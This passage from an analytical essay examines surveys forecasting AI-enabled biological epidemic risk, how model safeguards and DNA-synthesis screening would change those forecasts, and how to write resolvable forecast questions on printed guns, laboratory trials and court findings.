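Where the numbers are unknown, forecasters can ask people who might estimate them well. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for language models and epidemics in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In its own summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute calls it the largest of its kind. In the study, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that chance would change under 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

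The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% in a scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's written troubleshooting test. At the minimum death toll in the question, that increase means 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Some of the experts came from biosecurity workshops and think tanks, which are likely to attract people who worry about the subject, but the superforecasters gave similar answers.

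Most participants thought AI would not reach that score until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. The experts' current estimate is not necessarily 1.5%, because they gave that figure while imagining a world in which AI had advanced much faster than they expected, and they may have assumed that it could do many other things too. The laboratory trial of novices later suggested that AI with a high score on the written test helped less in practice than the experts had supposed.

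The two figures can't both stay unchanged either. If one person held both forecasts, the overall risk of 0.3% would be a weighted average of the risk with the capability and the risk without it. Even if the risk without it were zero, a 1.5% risk with it would mean the person gave the capability at most a one-in-five chance of arriving in time, since a fifth of 1.5% is 0.3%. Now that the capability has arrived, that person would have to raise the 0.3% figure, lower the 1.5% figure, or both.

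The survey also included a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus. The median expert's estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models closed with safeguards that were hard to bypass, and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. So the experts thought controls could remove most of the added risk even if the know-how had spread widely. The first condition is hard to meet, because it fails as soon as anyone releases an open-weight model that is good enough.

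Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel and also got a median of 0.3% before the results of the novices' trial came out. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately had a lower median, 0.18%, which fell to 0.10% afterwards. Skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not carry over to predicting epidemics, but it is one of the few ways to check anyone's judgement on the subject.

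These surveys are also not fully independent of Righetti's model. He co-wrote the 2025 study, and the institute helped run the survey in his report, so agreement between the surveys and the model is weaker support than it would be if the researchers were unconnected. Righetti also mentions a 2005 survey in which experts were much gloomier, giving a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. That question covered everything from an attack that kills nobody to the destruction of a city, so even a correct answer would have been of little use.

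### What to watch and what to ask

Waiting to see whether epidemics occur is a very poor way to judge between forecasts. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The first would give a 97% chance of ten years without an epidemic, and the second 86%, so ten quiet years would favour the lower estimate by odds of only 1.13 to 1. Forecasters need signs that appear sooner and more often, and they could look for them at the steps in the funnel.

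The best evidence on completion would come from new laboratory trials in which trained biologists as well as novices use current models. Access depends partly on how many suppliers check their customers and how long open-weight models take to match the leading hosted ones on the same biology tests. A shorter delay would leave less time to strengthen other defences before powerful help became available without a company monitoring its use.

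Interest is the hardest to observe. Court records are better evidence of it than online talk, because the people in them did something. Propaganda can also be evidence. Jihadist material for lone attackers has recommended knives and vehicles, and a lasting switch to a harder weapon would suggest that its writers thought their readers could now manage it. Court cases that merely mention AI will become less informative as people use AI for everything, because more defendants will have used it whether or not it helped.

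A good forecast question names an event, a threshold, a deadline and a source for deciding the outcome. The questions in the table include all four, whereas "Will AI make bioterrorism easier?" includes none. Forecasters can answer the table's questions without knowing how any weapon is made.

| Question | What would settle it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Will New York City police seize more than 123 printed guns in 2027? | The department's figures for the year | Whether printed guns are still spreading in a city where ghost guns overall have declined |
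| Will printed guns make up more than 10% of the privately made firearms that ATF traced in 2027? | National figures published by the end of 2029 | How much of the problem is printing and how much is kits |
| Will a randomised laboratory trial with at least 100 novices find a significant benefit from AI on its main measure? | The first such trial of 2026 or later models published by the end of 2028 | Whether AI helps beginners finish |
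| Will a court find that someone attempted a chemical or biological attack with technical help from an AI model? | A published judgment by the end of 2029 | Whether people with the intent are using AI for this |
| Will a deliberate biological attack kill at least ten people? | A public finding by a national government or the World Health Organization by the end of 2031 | Whether anyone has got through every step |

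The third question should be void if nobody runs another trial, because answering "no" would treat missing evidence as evidence that AI doesn't help. The New York question uses 123 as its threshold because that was the total for 2024, but a change in how police record printed guns could by itself move the count across it. Whoever writes the question should say in advance how to resolve it if that happens.

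Forecasters can also write down in advance how a result would change their forecasts, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to do this. The panel's median forecast for an outbreak would be 1.3% if half the people using AI completed the core laboratory tasks in a future trial, and 0.3% if only 5% did.

The best clue to the next advance in printed guns was probably the obstacle that designers complained about most. Forecasters should not ask in public about the equivalent obstacles for other weapons. A public list of the obstacles that still hold back biological weapons, with odds on which will be overcome first, would help people trying to make those weapons as well as forecasters. Questions about counts, trials and court findings are less precise about causes, but anyone can answer them safely.
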